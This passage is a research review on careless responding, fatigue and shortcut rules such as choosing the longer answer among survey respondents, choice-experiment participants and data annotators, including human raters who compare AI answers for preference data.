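On every scale, the straightliners look like better respondents because their alphas are higher. For negative acts and exclusion, an alpha of 0.79 means that the average covariance between items was about 43% of the average item variance. An alpha of 0.99 means it was about 95%, close to the 100% that would result if each person gave the same answer to every item.

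The high alpha values are partly a result of how Skogen and colleagues chose the group. They selected people for repeating answers, which itself raises alpha, so the values aren't independent evidence about carelessness. Only 14 people gave the same answer to all 64 statements, and some of the repetition may have been honest. A student who has never been bullied or excluded online would truthfully give the lowest answer to all five items on that scale. Skogen and colleagues say they could not separate valid from careless straightlining.

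Including the straightliners also had little effect on alpha for the full sample, changing it by 0.015 on average and by 0.05 at most. The algebra suggests that a larger share of straightliners would have changed alpha more. Bowling, Huang and DeSimone (2025), in *Insufficient Effort Responding to Psychological Assessments*, estimate that 5% to 15% of survey responses show notable carelessness, and that far more people are careless for part of a survey.

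### Correlations between unrelated questions

Careless answers can create links between different scales, just as they create agreement within one. Huang, Liu and Bowling (2015), in *Insufficient Effort Responding*, note that careless answers, as a group, tend to center near the middle of the response scale. If attentive people's answers to two questions are far from the middle, the careless group's answers will differ from theirs on both.

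Suppose attentive people average 4.5 out of 5 on two unrelated questions, with a variance of 0.5 on each. Another 10% of the sample answer at random, with a mean of 3 and a variance of 2. The two groups' means differ by 1.5 on both questions, so the mixed sample has a covariance of 0.1 × 0.9 × 1.5 × 1.5, or about 0.20. This produces a correlation of about 0.24, even though the questions are unrelated. If the attentive people averaged 1.5 on one of the questions instead, the correlation would be about −0.24, and if they averaged 3 on either question, it would be zero.

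Huang and colleagues found the pattern they expected in a personality questionnaire and a simulation, then showed in a sample of employees that carelessness could distort the relationship between two measures. This can lead to a false positive, where a researcher reports a link between two traits that is really a difference between people who read the questions and people who didn't.

Carelessness may inflate correlations even when the two measures come from different sources. *Confounding Effects of Insufficient Effort Responding Across Survey Sources* (2024) tested this with 398 employees, who described their own personalities while their supervisors rated their work. Controlling for carelessness weakened the correlations between personality and performance by an average of 0.08 for core tasks, 0.07 for helpful behavior beyond the job description and 0.14 for harmful behavior at work. The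 proposed explanation is that employees' carelessness in the survey is related to how supervisors rate their work. Statistical control can't prove this, because carelessness is also related to traits such as conscientiousness, and controlling for it may remove part of a real link. *Insufficient Effort Responding as a Potential Confound* (2021) found that careless people also did worse on objective tests, which can inflate the correlation between a test and a survey.

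*Careless Responding* (2024) reanalyzed data from three high-profile articles whose authors had screened out careless participants. Many of the published effects would have been larger, some dramatically, if they had kept everyone in. The paper also reviewed studies with paid online samples in two psychology journals and found that most had little or no screening.

Extra correlation can also hide real distinctions. Kam (2019), in *Careless Responding Threatens Factorial Analytic Results and Construct Validity of Personality Measure*, gave 436 students in Shanghai a questionnaire measuring six personality traits. Fifty-nine students failed at least three of five items that told them which answer to mark. When Kam included them, the analysis did not recover honesty as a separate trait, and the other traits were more strongly correlated than among the careful students alone.

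### The dispute over measures of sameness

Careless people who repeat themselves should be detectable from how little their answers vary, and two measures are commonly used for this. Longstring is the length of a person's longest run of identical answers. Intra-individual response variability (IRV) is the standard deviation of one person's answers, and a low value is suspicious. IRV detects some people whom longstring misses. For example, someone who alternates between 1 and 2 for twenty questions never gives the same answer twice in a row, but has an IRV of only 0.51.

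In *Careless responding in questionnaire measures* (2020), Goldammer, Annen and colleagues describe an experiment with 359 Swiss conscripts. They asked 121 to answer accurately, 119 to choose any option they liked on half the items in each scale, and 119 to give the opposite of their real answers on part of the questionnaire. Response time and four measures of inconsistency detected the careless groups. Longstring (the longest run of identical answers) and IRV (how much a person's answers vary across items) did not, and Goldammer and colleagues called them ineffective.

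Denison and Wiernik (2022), in *Careless Response Processes are Heterogeneous*, replied that the experiment could not have shown anything else. Giving the opposite answer requires attention, because the person has to read the question and work out a real answer first. The other instruction invited people to scatter their answers. Neither instruction gave them a reason to repeat one option, so there was hardly any excessive sameness to detect. Naturally careless people sometimes do repeat one option, as 3.5% of participants did in a dataset that Denison and Wiernik cite. They suggested giving participants a goal instead of a pattern to follow, such as finishing as quickly as possible while still appearing careful.

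*Careless responding detection revisited* (Goldammer, Stöckli and colleagues, 2024) reports five experiments that used an instruction much like this. In the first, 357 conscripts watched a five-minute video of an actor playing an officer candidate and then rated him on 60 personality items, half of them reverse-worded. One group answered carefully. The others had to answer either the last third of the items or all of them as fast as they could without being caught.

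The experiments scored each measure by the chance that it would rate a randomly chosen careless set of answers as more suspicious than a careful one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. For people who were careless only in the last third, longstring and IRV did no better than guessing. For those careless throughout, longstring scored 0.64, IRV 0.62 and response time 0.87. In the fifth experiment, with online workers, the scores for those careless throughout were 0.69 for longstring, 0.66 for IRV and 0.92 for response time.

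The critics were therefore right that "ineffective" was too strong, but both measures still look weak. They may do better outside the laboratory, because a bored respondent who expects no check, unlike someone trying not to be caught, has no good reason to avoid clicking the same option sixty times.

These experiments also show reliability falling. In the fifth, the fully careless group's alphas were between 0.85 and 0.94 when they first answered carefully, and between 0.08 and 0.41 when they answered carelessly. With half the items reverse-worded, the algebra suggests that scattered answers should lower alpha, as should straightlining unless it is very common.

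*Understanding when mixture models effectively identify careless responding* (2026) explains that researchers now generally advise combining several measures, because each is sensitive to only one type of carelessness. In the first of the 2024 experiments, response time, longstring and IRV together caught 63% of the fully careless people and wrongly flagged 5% of the careful ones. Response time probably accounted for most of that accuracy, since it was nearly as accurate alone. Longstring and IRV would rarely catch a rater who always picks the longer AI answer, because shuffling the answers' positions spreads that rater's clicks about evenly between left and right.

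## What fatigue and difficulty do to long series of choices

Choice experiments are the closest relative of preference annotation that researchers have studied at length. A respondent picks one of two or more options, such as two routes to work that differ in travel time and cost, and repeats this with new sets of options, usually eight to twenty times. Researchers fit the choices with the Bradley–Terry formula, or a version of it for more than two options. The experimenter decides what every option contains, so the fit gives a weight for each feature, whereas a developer with AI preference data only sees which answer won. Researchers can then check whether and how the weights change as people get tired.

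### Two predictions about fatigue

A tired person might make more mistakes while still caring about the same features in the same proportions, which would lower the scale. Or they might simplify their rule, dropping some features and relying on one that is easy to see. The weights would then shift, and the scale could stay the same or even rise.

These are harder to tell apart than they sound. Suppose a rater's choices follow

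log-odds of choosing A = scale × (a × accuracy + b × length)

where accuracy is +1 if A is the more accurate answer and −1 if B is, and length works the same way. At first the rater cares equally about both, so a, b and the scale are all 1. In half the pairs one answer is both more accurate and longer, and the rater picks it 88% of the time. In the other half the two features conflict, and the rater is split 50–50.

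An analyst now looks at the rater's later choices, keeps the weights fixed, and estimates only the scale:

| Later behavior | Picks the longer answer when it is also more accurate | Picks the longer answer when it is less accurate | Fitted scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 88% | 50% | 1 |
| More noise | 73% | 50% | 0.5 |
| Length only, with some slips | 88% | 88% | 1 |
| Length only, with few slips | 95% | 95% | 1.47 |

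A rater who has stopped looking at accuracy can produce the same estimated scale as before. With equal weights, the formula predicts a 50–50 split on pairs where accuracy and length conflict, at any scale. Those pairs therefore don't affect the estimate, even though they are where the rater's behavior changed. The analyst would have to estimate the two weights separately to see the weight on accuracy drop from 1 to 0 and the weight on length rise from 1 to 2.

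A falling scale is also ambiguous. If a rater had started by giving accuracy a weight of 1 and length a weight of 0.5, then switched to length and followed it 95% of the time, the fitted scale would be about 0.8. The drop would look like noise from fatigue, even though the rater had become very predictable.

### Evidence on noise

The standard reference for fatigue is a 1994 paper by Bradley and Daly. People in their survey made up to sixteen pairwise choices, thirteen on average, and the scale fell significantly over the series. Researchers have often cited this as a reason to keep surveys short.

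Daly later helped check the result on more data in *Not bored yet* (Hess, Hensher and Daly, 2012), which reanalyzed five travel surveys from the UK, Denmark, Australia and the United States. Each respondent saw the choices in random order, so the harder questions could not have been concentrated at the end. The table gives the scale on the last choice for seven of the samples, from the simpler of the paper's two models.

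| Sample | People | Choices each | Scale on the last choice (first choice = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlanta toll roads, first sample | 1,563 | 8 | 1.00 |
| Atlanta toll roads, second sample | 1,146 | 8 | 1.17 |
| Atlanta toll roads, third sample | 1,110 | 8 | 1.23 |
| Rail time, cost and safety | 397 | 15 | 1.61 |
| Danish commuters | 472 | up to 8 | 1.21 |
| Danish non-commuters | 1,725 | up to 8 | 0.61 |
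| Sydney commuters | 237 | 16 | 1.34 |

Only the second and third Atlanta samples and the Danish non-commuters differed significantly from 1. The other two samples, Sydney non-commuters and commuters in another Australian city, showed no steady decline either. If anything, people seem to have become more consistent as they learned the task.

Among the Danish non-commuters, the apparent exception, scale fell to 0.35 on the second choice and then partly recovered, which is a strange pattern for fatigue. Hess and colleagues traced it to the first choice, where respondents were much more likely to pick the option on the left. This made the first choice easy to predict, so its scale was high and the later choices looked noisy by comparison. The shortcut made respondents consistent while they were still fresh and new to the task. In some of the other surveys, respondents' tendency to favor particular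 options regardless of their contents also weakened over the series.

Bradley and Daly may have found something so different partly because their survey drew nine options for each person and kept pairing them until there was a full ranking. Respondents may have seen the same options again and again and become bored.

Other studies do find rising noise. Bansback, Hole and colleagues (2014), in *Testing a discrete choice experiment including duration to value health states*, had 1,799 people in the UK make fifteen choices between lives of different length and health. The scale, which falls as noise rises, was 8% lower in the middle five choices and 13% lower in the last five than in the first five. The same blocks of questions appeared early for some people and late for others, so this is reasonably good evidence of fatigue.

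The effect is also small. Someone who would pick an option 75% of the time at the start would pick it about 72% of the time at the end. The researchers wanted scores for 3,125 health states, and these barely changed. Scores from the first five choices correlated at 0.985 with those from the last five. A test for any shift in the weights was only just significant. However, Bansback and colleagues had already removed 396 people, 17% of those who started the choices, for finishing the survey in under three minutes, so the result describes people who made at least some effort.

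The other studies that Hess and colleagues review had mixed results. Some found no change, and some found only learning. Several found that the scale rose for a while and then fell, including one with 96 choices per person. One compared people answering by mail with people answering online, and only the online group got worse. This result is perhaps the most relevant to raters, who also work at a screen, but it comes from a single study.

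Over ten or twenty choices, noise from fatigue seems real but modest and far from universal. These surveys are weak evidence about raters, who probably make far more comparisons than any of the respondents did. Reading two long answers is also more tiring than comparing two travel times.

### Evidence on the weights

Hess and colleagues also estimated a separate set of weights for each position in the series. This fitted significantly better in every sample but one, so something besides the scale was changing. Most of the variation looked random, but there were a few trends, such as growing attention to time, cost and safety in the rail survey, which they interpreted as people discovering what they wanted. They acknowledge that a shift in focus to a subset of features could indicate either learning or fatigue.

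These results are all averages over whole samples, so they could hide a minority who changed a lot. *Learning, fatigue and preference formation in discrete choice experiments* (Campbell, Boeri and colleagues, 2015) looked for such a minority among 624 people in Ireland, who each made sixteen choices about paying to save rare fish in a lake. The model allowed for some people whose weights changed and others whose noise changed, in the first eight choices, the last four, or both. It classified about two-thirds of people as stable, about 17% as changing in their weights, and about 17% as changing in their noise.

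About 12% of the sample changed their weights late in the series. In the last four choices, they seemed to give price a very large weight, and the average weight they gave to saving a species was indistinguishable from zero. We would expect this pattern if they had switched to simply choosing the cheaper plan.

But there is a problem with reading this as fatigue. Nearly all of the same people also appeared to be very sensitive to price in the first eight choices. The model gives everyone the same price weight in the four middle choices, so it has no place for a person who went by price from start to finish. Such a person would fit best in the group that changed both early and late. Some of the apparent learning and fatigue may therefore be a price rule that never changed at all. (This is an inference from how the model works; Campbell and colleagues don't test it.)

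The group whose noise changed didn't show the usual pattern of fatigue either. Their answers were much more random in the middle four choices than in the first eight, as you would expect from fatigue, but the estimates suggest they became less random again at the end.

*Accommodating satisficing behavior in stated choice experiments* (Sandorf and Campbell, 2019) tested 944 possible definitions of "good enough" on choices between packs of chicken fillets. Some people seemed to take the first option that met a standard, but only a minority kept to one standard throughout. Weighing the options was still the most common behavior.

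### Reading less and predicting worse

The best evidence that people simplify their choices comes from tracking what they look at. Li, Krefeld-Schwalb and colleagues (2022), in *The More You Ask, the Less You Get*, suggest that each additional question provides more information about a person's preferences but also gives the person more practice at the task. With practice, people develop ways of choosing that suit the task but may have little to do with how they choose elsewhere. At some point, this distortion could outweigh the benefit of the extra information.

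Li and colleagues first recruited 353 people online to make 32 choices between a smaller sum of money soon and a larger sum later. A programming error made some people skip questions when they clicked too fast. Dropping them left 300 and probably removed some of the most hurried participants. The two amounts and two delays in each question were hidden in four boxes that opened when the mouse passed over them. On average, people opened 8.9 boxes on the first question and 4.9 on the last. Much of this drop could just be less rereading, and Li and colleagues say it may reflect familiarity.

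The order in which people opened the boxes is more informative. As the series went on, they moved less often between the amount and delay of one option and more often compared the two options on a single feature. Comparisons of the amounts increased faster when the delays were shown in days, and comparisons of the delays increased faster when the same delays were shown in hours. People who saw hours were also less willing to wait for the larger sum, even though the choices were the same, so the format was influencing their apparent preferences.

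People whose comparisons of amounts increased the most also became more patient (a correlation of 0.31). The correlation for delays was in the expected direction but close to zero. On average, patience didn't change over the series, perhaps because different people simplified in different directions.

The last 16 questions repeated the first 16 with slightly altered amounts, so the answers could be checked for consistency. Consistency didn't change with a question's position. A researcher who looked only at consistency would have concluded that a question's position had no effect on the answers.

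Another of their studies used eye tracking to test whether the later choices were still useful. It reanalyzed data from 70 people who made 20 choices, each among four laptops that differed on six features, including price, screen size and processor speed. One participant, drawn at random, would receive a laptop they had chosen. People looked at 77% of the available information on the first question and 61% on the last, and their attention became more concentrated on a few features. The estimated weights also changed. Larger screens were worth more than smaller ones until about the eighth question, but not afterward.

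Each person also made one separate choice among six laptops, either before or after the main series. Li and colleagues estimated each person's preferences from the first two questions, then the first three, and so on up to all 20. For each estimate, they measured the probability it gave to the laptop the person had picked in the separate choice, which would be 17% by guessing.

| When people made the separate choice | Best prediction | Questions used |
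|---|---|---|
| After the series | 69% | 6 |
| Before the series | 56% | 3 |

Both peaks were statistically significant. This is surprising because each estimate includes all the earlier answers, so adding later ones would normally improve the prediction or leave it about the same. Here, adding them made it worse. The concentration of attention accounted for part of the decline, although the link between concentration and poorer prediction was only borderline significant (p = 0.059).

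This result calls for caution because the sample was only 70 people, and each made only one separate choice. That choice was also 20 times as likely to determine the prize as any single question in the series, so people may have taken more care over it. And unlike in the travel surveys, everyone saw the 20 questions in the same order. If questions 7 to 20 were less informative about the separate choice, prediction could get worse even if nobody changed how they chose.

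Li and colleagues also looked for peaks in larger samples, using a 20-question test of how people trade money against time. Among 1,308 people, the test best predicted answers to a different set of money questions after seven or nine questions, depending on which aspect of their preferences was used. Prediction of self-reported behavior, such as smoking and flossing, leveled off after about six questions without a significant peak. In another sample of 417 people, prediction of credit scores leveled off after about seven, also without a significant peak. The test picks each new question to be a close call for that person, so the later questions were harder, and some of the decline after the peak could be ordinary error.

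They had expected more noise but found what looked more like a growing reliance on strategies. They don't commit to one explanation for this. Participants might have read less, learned which features they cared about, adopted a simple rule, or become bored, and different people may have done different things.

The result is worrying if it holds for raters. A user typically reads one answer because they need it, while a rater on the hundredth pair has had plenty of practice at telling answers apart quickly, possibly by relying on length or formatting. The developer would then get an increasingly precise estimate of how raters compare answers, but that estimate could become a worse guide to what users want.

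### Consistent choices at a bad time of day

Researchers can also test whether tired people make noisier choices by studying them when they are sleepy. In *Sleepiness, Choice Consistency, and Risk Preferences*, Castillo, Dickinson and Petrie (2014) used a questionnaire to find people who are most alert in the morning or in the evening. They randomly assigned each person to a session at 7:30 a.m. or 10 p.m. and didn't offer the other time to those who couldn't come. Of the 202 participants, 114 came at the time of day when they are usually more alert and 88 at the time when they are usually less alert. The second group reported being sleepier.

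Each person divided tokens between two accounts 50 times. After each decision the computer picked one account with equal probability, and only the tokens in that account counted. An even split was therefore safe, and putting more into one account was riskier. The exchange rate between the accounts varied, so some rounds rewarded risk more than others.

With this many decisions, the researchers could look for contradictions. If someone picks division A when B was available, and later picks B when A was available, no stable preference explains both choices. The researchers scored each person on a standard index, where 1 means no contradictions. At the good time of day, 78% of people scored above 0.9, compared with 83% at the bad time. The sleepy group did slightly better, but the difference wasn't significant.

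The sleepy group did, however, choose safe, even splits less often. Their tolerance for risk, measured by the sure payment they would treat as equal to a gamble, was about 4.4 percentage points higher. Castillo and colleagues argue that noise can't explain the difference, because noisier choices would have contained more contradictions.

The argument is sound, but the effect on risk is not very robust. It was no longer significant among only the people with the most consistent choices, though that sample was also smaller. The journal version, *Sleepiness, choice consistency, and risk preferences*, reports that with a control for gender, one of the main results had a p-value of 0.062 under the more cautious method of calculating standard errors. The median decision time was 7 seconds at the good time of day and 8 at the bad time, so the sleepy people weren't rushing.

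It isn't clear that the sleepy people were using a shortcut either. The obvious shortcut would be to put everything in the account with the better rate, but they weren't more likely to make such extreme choices. So the experiment is evidence that tiredness can change choices without making them less consistent, but it is weaker evidence for any particular rule. It also tested the effect of time of day in an hour-long session, so it provides little evidence about what happens over a long shift.

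### When options differ on everything

Even in a short series, difficulty can push people to choose by a single feature. In one survey, 525 people made two sets of choices between plans for end-of-life care. The researchers built the first set to extract as much statistical information as possible from each question, using only the best and worst levels of every feature. This forces people to trade every feature against the others, which is unpleasant. Sixty percent of respondents answered all eight questions using one feature, and most of them picked the cheapest plan every time.

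The second set had four questions that required less trading off between features. A third of the single-feature group, or 20% of all respondents, then departed from their rule at least once. For these people, "choose the cheapest" was apparently a way of coping with the hard questions rather than a fixed priority. That share could be too high, because one careless click counted as a departure, or too low, because four questions gave people few chances to depart. The other 40% of respondents stuck to one feature in both sets, and some of them may really have cared most about cost.

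The harder set also produced smaller weights on average. A researcher who looked only at the weights would conclude that people had weaker preferences or made more errors, and could easily miss that most of them were following a rule perfectly.

Comparing two AI answers is probably more like the harder set. It may be worse, because a rater has to find the differences by reading instead of seeing them in a table of features.

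### Evidence against a buildup of shortcuts

If fatigue pushes people into simple rules, they should use those rules more often toward the end of a long session. Banavar and Bansak (2026), in *Classifying strategy use in multiattribute subjective choice*, ran the largest test of this so far. In their main experiment, 1,964 Americans made 90 choices: 30 between immigrants to admit, 30 between Senate candidates and 30 between climate policies, with the topics in random order. Each option had six features. They then used a statistical model to identify which of four strategies best matched each person's choices on each topic.

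The most common strategy was "take the best", which means deciding by the most important feature on which the options differ. When the options differed on all six features, 53.7% of people used it, compared with 44.6% when the options tied on one to three features. Weighing all the features was the next most common strategy, at 29.8% and 39.9% respectively. In the end-of-life survey, too, more people used a single feature when the options differed on every feature.

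However, neither "take the best" nor random choice became systematically more common in the third block, after people had made 60 choices. Most people also changed strategy between topics (66.6% without ties and 76.2% with them). Banavar and Bansak argue that if people used "take the best" just because they don't bother with surveys, they would have used it on every topic.

The evidence on switching is weaker than the percentages make it look, because the model sometimes mislabels people's strategies. In simulations of people who slip on 10% of choices, it correctly labeled 89% of those using "take the best" and about 72% of those weighing everything (in the version without ties). If the mistakes are independent across topics, roughly 30% of people who always use "take the best" would appear to switch at least once, as would roughly 60% of those who always weigh everything. The observed rates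 are higher than both, so some of the switching is probably real.

The labels also describe people's choices better than their thinking. Someone who weighs all six features but cares overwhelmingly about one will make the same choices as someone who looks only at that one. However, people labeled as using "take the best" answered faster than those labeled as weighing everything, and ties slowed down only the "take the best" group, who would have had to move on to another feature. These response times are hard to explain if most of that group were reading every feature.

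This result may not contradict the laptop study. The stable share of "take the best" is evidence against a gradual shift to shortcuts over 90 choices, but the comparison is between blocks of 30, and each block began with a new topic, which may have renewed people's attention. In the laptop study, the best predictions came after three to six questions. If people settle into a simple rule that quickly, they would do it near the start of every block, and the third block would look like the first.

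The natural way to check raters for fatigue is to compare the beginning of a shift with the end. This would catch a rater who gradually wears down but miss one who found a shortcut in the first ten minutes and used it all day.

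## Fatigue and low effort among data annotators

Data annotators label text and images for AI developers, sometimes for months at a time. Raters who compare AI answers are one kind of annotator, so studies of annotation are more relevant to them than survey research is. In the largest of these studies, accuracy held up well over long stretches of work. But annotators can settle into a habit without their accuracy dropping, and nobody appears to have measured whether raters rely more on answer length as a session goes on.

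### The work and its incentives

Working conditions vary a lot. In one careful project, described in *PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026), 15 experienced annotators compared AI answers in seven languages for about $25 an hour. For each pair, they read a request and two answers of roughly 220 words each, checked facts where needed, picked a winner on five criteria, and wrote a reason for each choice. Each pair took 12 minutes on average, so an eight-hour day would cover about 40 pairs.

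For *Tracing How Annotators Think*, de Langis, Walker and colleagues (2025) paid 300 people from a crowdsourcing site $3 each to complete a tutorial and judge ten pairs. Not counting the tutorial, someone who spent three minutes on each pair would earn $6 an hour, and someone who spent one minute would earn $18.

There is often no correct answer to check the choices against. In this study, agreement between people who judged the same pair was only 0.25, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Because people can disagree honestly, a manager can learn very little from a single odd choice.

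The table matches these features to the three causes of satisficing in Krosnick's theory. The matching is an inference from survey research.

| Feature of the work | Cause | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|
| Long answers that differ in several ways | Difficulty | Each comparison takes more reading and weighing |
| Specialist subjects | Ability | Raters who can't check the facts have to go by something else |
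| Many similar items | Motivation | Raters get bored |
| Pay per item | Motivation | Careful reading lowers hourly earnings |
| No correct answer | Motivation | Careful and careless raters may get the same feedback |

*Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) provides a little evidence on the effects of difficulty. In one experiment, people learned a demanding rule for comparisons and then had to use it in an unfamiliar setting. Their choices didn't move toward the rule, even though they agreed with it more than another group agreed with an easier one. They also found it harder to focus. The paper suggests that mental load and fatigue interfered, but this is a hypothesis, and the task didn't involve chatbot answers.

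### Accuracy over months of work

Hata, Krishna and colleagues (2016), in *A Glimpse Far into the Future*, analyzed about nine million annotations that crowd workers produced over three to nine months. Some workers described parts of images, some wrote questions and answers about images, and some checked those questions and answers. Among people who completed at least 100 tasks, accuracy hardly moved:

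| Task | Accuracy at the start | Accuracy at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Describing images | 97.9% | 96.6% |
| Writing questions and answers | 88.4% | 87.5% |
| Checking questions and answers | 88.1% | 89.0% |

An experiment with 1,134 workers tested whether people do only what they need to get paid. Some had to get 70% of recent attention checks right and others 96%, and only some could see their own rating. Average ratings were between 93% and 95% in all four groups, so even workers who needed only 70% scored well above it on average.

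This is good evidence that workers don't generally become careless over time, but it may not apply to raters. The checks were very easy (one asked whether "a very tall sailboat" described a woman in a white dress), so workers would have saved little effort by being careless. Workers could also stop whenever they liked, and of the 267 people who faced the 96% threshold and could see their rating, 200 quit once they fell below it. A rater on a fixed shift can't leave as easily. The analysis of the nine million annotations also tracked each person across all the tasks they ever did, which would average out a slump at the end of each day.

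Accuracy checks also failed to catch one kind of low effort. Some workers wrote generic descriptions that were true of almost any image, and other workers marked them as correct. Hata and colleagues measured how varied each person's phrases were and classed about 7% of the people describing images, and 2% of those writing questions, as satisficing. Their low effort followed a pattern, much like picking the longer answer, and both rules produce work that passes inspection.

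Workers seemed to settle on a strategy within their first few tasks. A worker's average accuracy on the first five tasks predicted their accuracy on the last tenth of their work with an average error of 3.4 percentage points, compared with 6.9 for a baseline that assumed every worker was average. If raters behave the same way, they may adopt a shortcut early and keep using it.

Averages can also hide individuals who do give up. *CIFAR-10H* is a set of image labels from 2,571 people, who each labeled 200 images in sequence, with an average accuracy of 94.9%. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) describes one who was nearly perfect for about 120 images and then got much worse, failing four of ten attention checks along the way. This example came from a search for people whose accuracy changed, so it isn't typical. Accuracy alone can't show whether this person began answering at random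 or kept choosing the same label.

### Drift toward a default label

*Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger decline. Three students labeled the sentiment of about 3,500 tweets in Setswana, a language of southern Africa, mostly as positive, negative or neutral. Agreement fell from 0.92 in the first batch of 500 to 0.60 in the seventh. Meanwhile, the average run of identical labels grew from about 1.4–1.5 in training to 1.7–1.9 in the last two batches, clearly for two of the students and more weakly for the third. The paper interprets the longer runs as "autopilot" labeling.

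The falling agreement looks like noise and the longer runs look like a pattern, but neither is conclusive. Two students who drifted toward different defaults, such as "negative" and "neutral", would also agree less, without any randomness. And runs get longer when one label becomes more common. If each label is independent of the one before, the average run length is

1 / (1 − the sum of the squared label shares)

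The finished dataset is 15% positive, 42% negative and 43% neutral, which would give an average run of 1.62 identical labels by chance. Shares of 60%, 33% and 7% would give an average of 1.9. The longer runs could come from students repeating the previous label, students favoring one label, or a different mix of tweets. The mix of tweets can't fully explain them, because all three students labeled the same tweets and one of them changed less.

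Fatigue is only one possible cause. The later batches overlapped with deadlines and exam preparation, and the students spread their work over more days. Agreement was 0.98 on tweets that all three labeled within the same minute and 0.65 on tweets they labeled more than a day apart. Abdulmumin and colleagues suggest that people working at the same time share similar energy levels and interpretations. The students were supposed to work independently, but the close timing makes it hard to rule out that some were talking to each other.

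Labels can also shift between days without changing during a session. *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026) had two people mark which uses of a rhetorical construction in research papers they found annoying. One person's rate of "annoying" labels on 2026 papers rose from 5.6% in the first batch to 10.0% in the second, labeled on a different day. The rate was flat within each batch, which fits a change of standard between days better than tiredness during a session. Items came in random order, so the order of the material can't easily explain the rise.

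### The order of the questions

In *Annotation Sensitivity*, Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023) randomly assigned 917 people to one of five layouts for the same labeling task. Each person judged up to 50 tweets for hate speech and for offensive language, and every layout covered the same 3,000 tweets.

| Layout | Labeled offensive | Labeled hate speech |
|---|---|---|
| Both questions on one screen | 51.6% | 26.8% |
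| Two screens per tweet, hate speech first | 58.8% | 29.6% |
| Two screens per tweet, offensive language first | 58.5% | 28.2% |
| All tweets for hate speech, then all for offensive language | 54.4% | 33.5% |
| All tweets for offensive language, then all for hate speech | 59.0% | 31.8% |

The last two rows are the most relevant to fatigue. People used each label less when it came in the second block, at 54.4% instead of 59.0% for offensive language and 31.8% instead of 33.5% for hate speech. Kern and colleagues suggest that fatigue may explain why AI models predicted the offensive-language labels less well when those labels came from the second block.

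If tired people had answered at random, both shares would have moved toward 50%. The share for offensive language did, but the share for hate speech moved slightly away from it. A growing tendency to answer "no" fits both changes better, but the experiment can't show whether low effort caused it. The tendency could also have arisen because people had already read every tweet once by the second block, or because tweets seemed less offensive after 50 decisions about hate speech.

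The one-screen layout produced the fewest labels of both kinds. Annotators had to click twice to mark a tweet as both hateful and offensive but could move on after one click, so some may have stopped at one.

An earlier experiment by Beck and colleagues in 2022 only partly matches these results. Kern and colleagues report that people in that experiment labeled 46.6% of tweets as hate speech when that question came first. When the offensive-language question came first, people labeled 39.3% as hate speech and 33.8% as offensive language, though these two figures may have been swapped, since they don't fit the accompanying description. Either way, the share labeled as hate speech was at least seven percentage points lower when that question came second, compared with a gap of only 1.4 points in the later two-screen layouts. The one-screen layout produced the highest share of offensive-language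 labels in 2022 but the lowest in 2023. Layout clearly affects labels, but its effect seems hard to predict from one study to the next.

### Learning and contrast with earlier items

Fatigue is easy to confuse with the effects of people learning the task as they go and judging each item partly against the one before it. Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn (2017), in *Sequence Effects in Crowdsourced Annotations*, measured the second effect by testing whether a person's last label predicted their next one, after controlling for the item's actual quality or correct label.

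In one task, people read about two events and said which had happened first. Among reasonably accurate workers, choosing one label lowered the odds of choosing it again on the next item by about 43%, the opposite of straightlining. The workers may have expected the labels to even out, or the previous item may have made the next one look different by contrast.

When people scored translations on a sliding scale, the dependence went the other way, and each score was pulled toward the previous one. The table shows how many standard deviations higher a score was when the one before it was one standard deviation higher.

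| Position among 100 translations | Good workers | Rejected workers |
|---|---|---|
| First third | 0.044 | 0.179 |
| Middle third | 0.032 | 0.173 |
| Last third | 0.015 | 0.225 |

Good workers' scores tended to stay close to the previous one, but this effect shrank over time, which suggests they were learning how to use the scale. If fatigue had caused the effect, it should have grown. The rejected workers showed no such improvement, and Mathur and colleagues suggest they may not have been putting in enough effort. If so, their low effort showed up partly as a pattern, with each score staying close to the one before.

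Everyone saw the translations in the same order, so averaging didn't remove the effect. Even with scores averaged over 15 workers, a translation that followed a good one scored 0.12 standard deviations higher than one that followed a bad one. The paper recommends giving each person a different random order. Pairwise comparisons may be less vulnerable, because both answers follow the same earlier item and any shift that affects them equally cancels out. (This is an inference, and contrast could still affect them unequally if, say, the previous pair made one answer look short.)

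Annotators also get faster as they learn, so speed is a poor measure of effort. In the study of nine million annotations, the time per check fell from 4.5 seconds to under 3.4 with no loss of accuracy. The Setswana students sped up from about 20 seconds per tweet to under 9, but most of that change came between the first and second batches, when agreement was stable. Agreement fell most sharply after their speed had leveled off.

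### Breaks and session length

Annotators report getting worn down. In interviews for *How Crowd Worker Factors Influence Subjective Annotations* (2023), one said they had to leave the computer about every 30 minutes when labeling hate speech, but not on other tasks. Another said they might choose "non-hate speech" on days when they felt the world was too sensitive. That would bias the labels in one direction rather than add random error, though the bias comes from mood and not necessarily from low effort.

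It is less clear whether tiredness changes the labels. *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026) surveyed seven people after they had rated stories. Three reported fatigue. One of them said it would have changed their ratings, and the other two said "maybe". Their pace had stayed stable. A survey this small, based on people's own impressions, isn't enough to distinguish noise from a pattern.

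Short breaks seem to help people keep working. In an experiment on a crowdsourcing site, reported in *Inserting Micro-Breaks into Crowdsourcing Workflows*, Rzeszotarski, Chi and colleagues found that brief breaks kept more workers on the task for the same pay. This result measures whether workers stay, not how well they judge. In *Comparing Relaxation Versus Mastery Microbreak Activity*, 199 people were randomly assigned to one of two kinds of 40-second break or to no break. The breaks improved performance on a monotonous task other than annotation. Neither result shows whether a break makes a rater less likely to use a shortcut.

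Some simulations of tired annotators assume in advance how fatigue affects them. *Improving Annotator Selection in Active Learning* (Mortágua, 2025) represents fatigue as a 2% or 4% loss of performance. These simulated annotators make more mistakes but never switch to a different rule for choosing labels, so a method that works well on them could still fail with people who switch rules.

### How raters read AI answers

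The ten-pair study recorded what people read as they compared chatbot answers. The text was blurred until they moved the mouse over it. People often skipped the ends of answers, and they skipped more of the answer they rejected (21.7 words on average) than of the one they chose (15.6). De Langis and colleagues think people often recognize the worse answer early and stop reading it.

This is a sensible way to save effort if the beginning is bad enough. It would also happen if people decided by length and then read just enough to feel comfortable with the choice. The blurring hid the words but presumably not each answer's length, so people could have compared lengths before reading. People showed no overall preference for the left or right side, which rules out choosing by side as a common habit.

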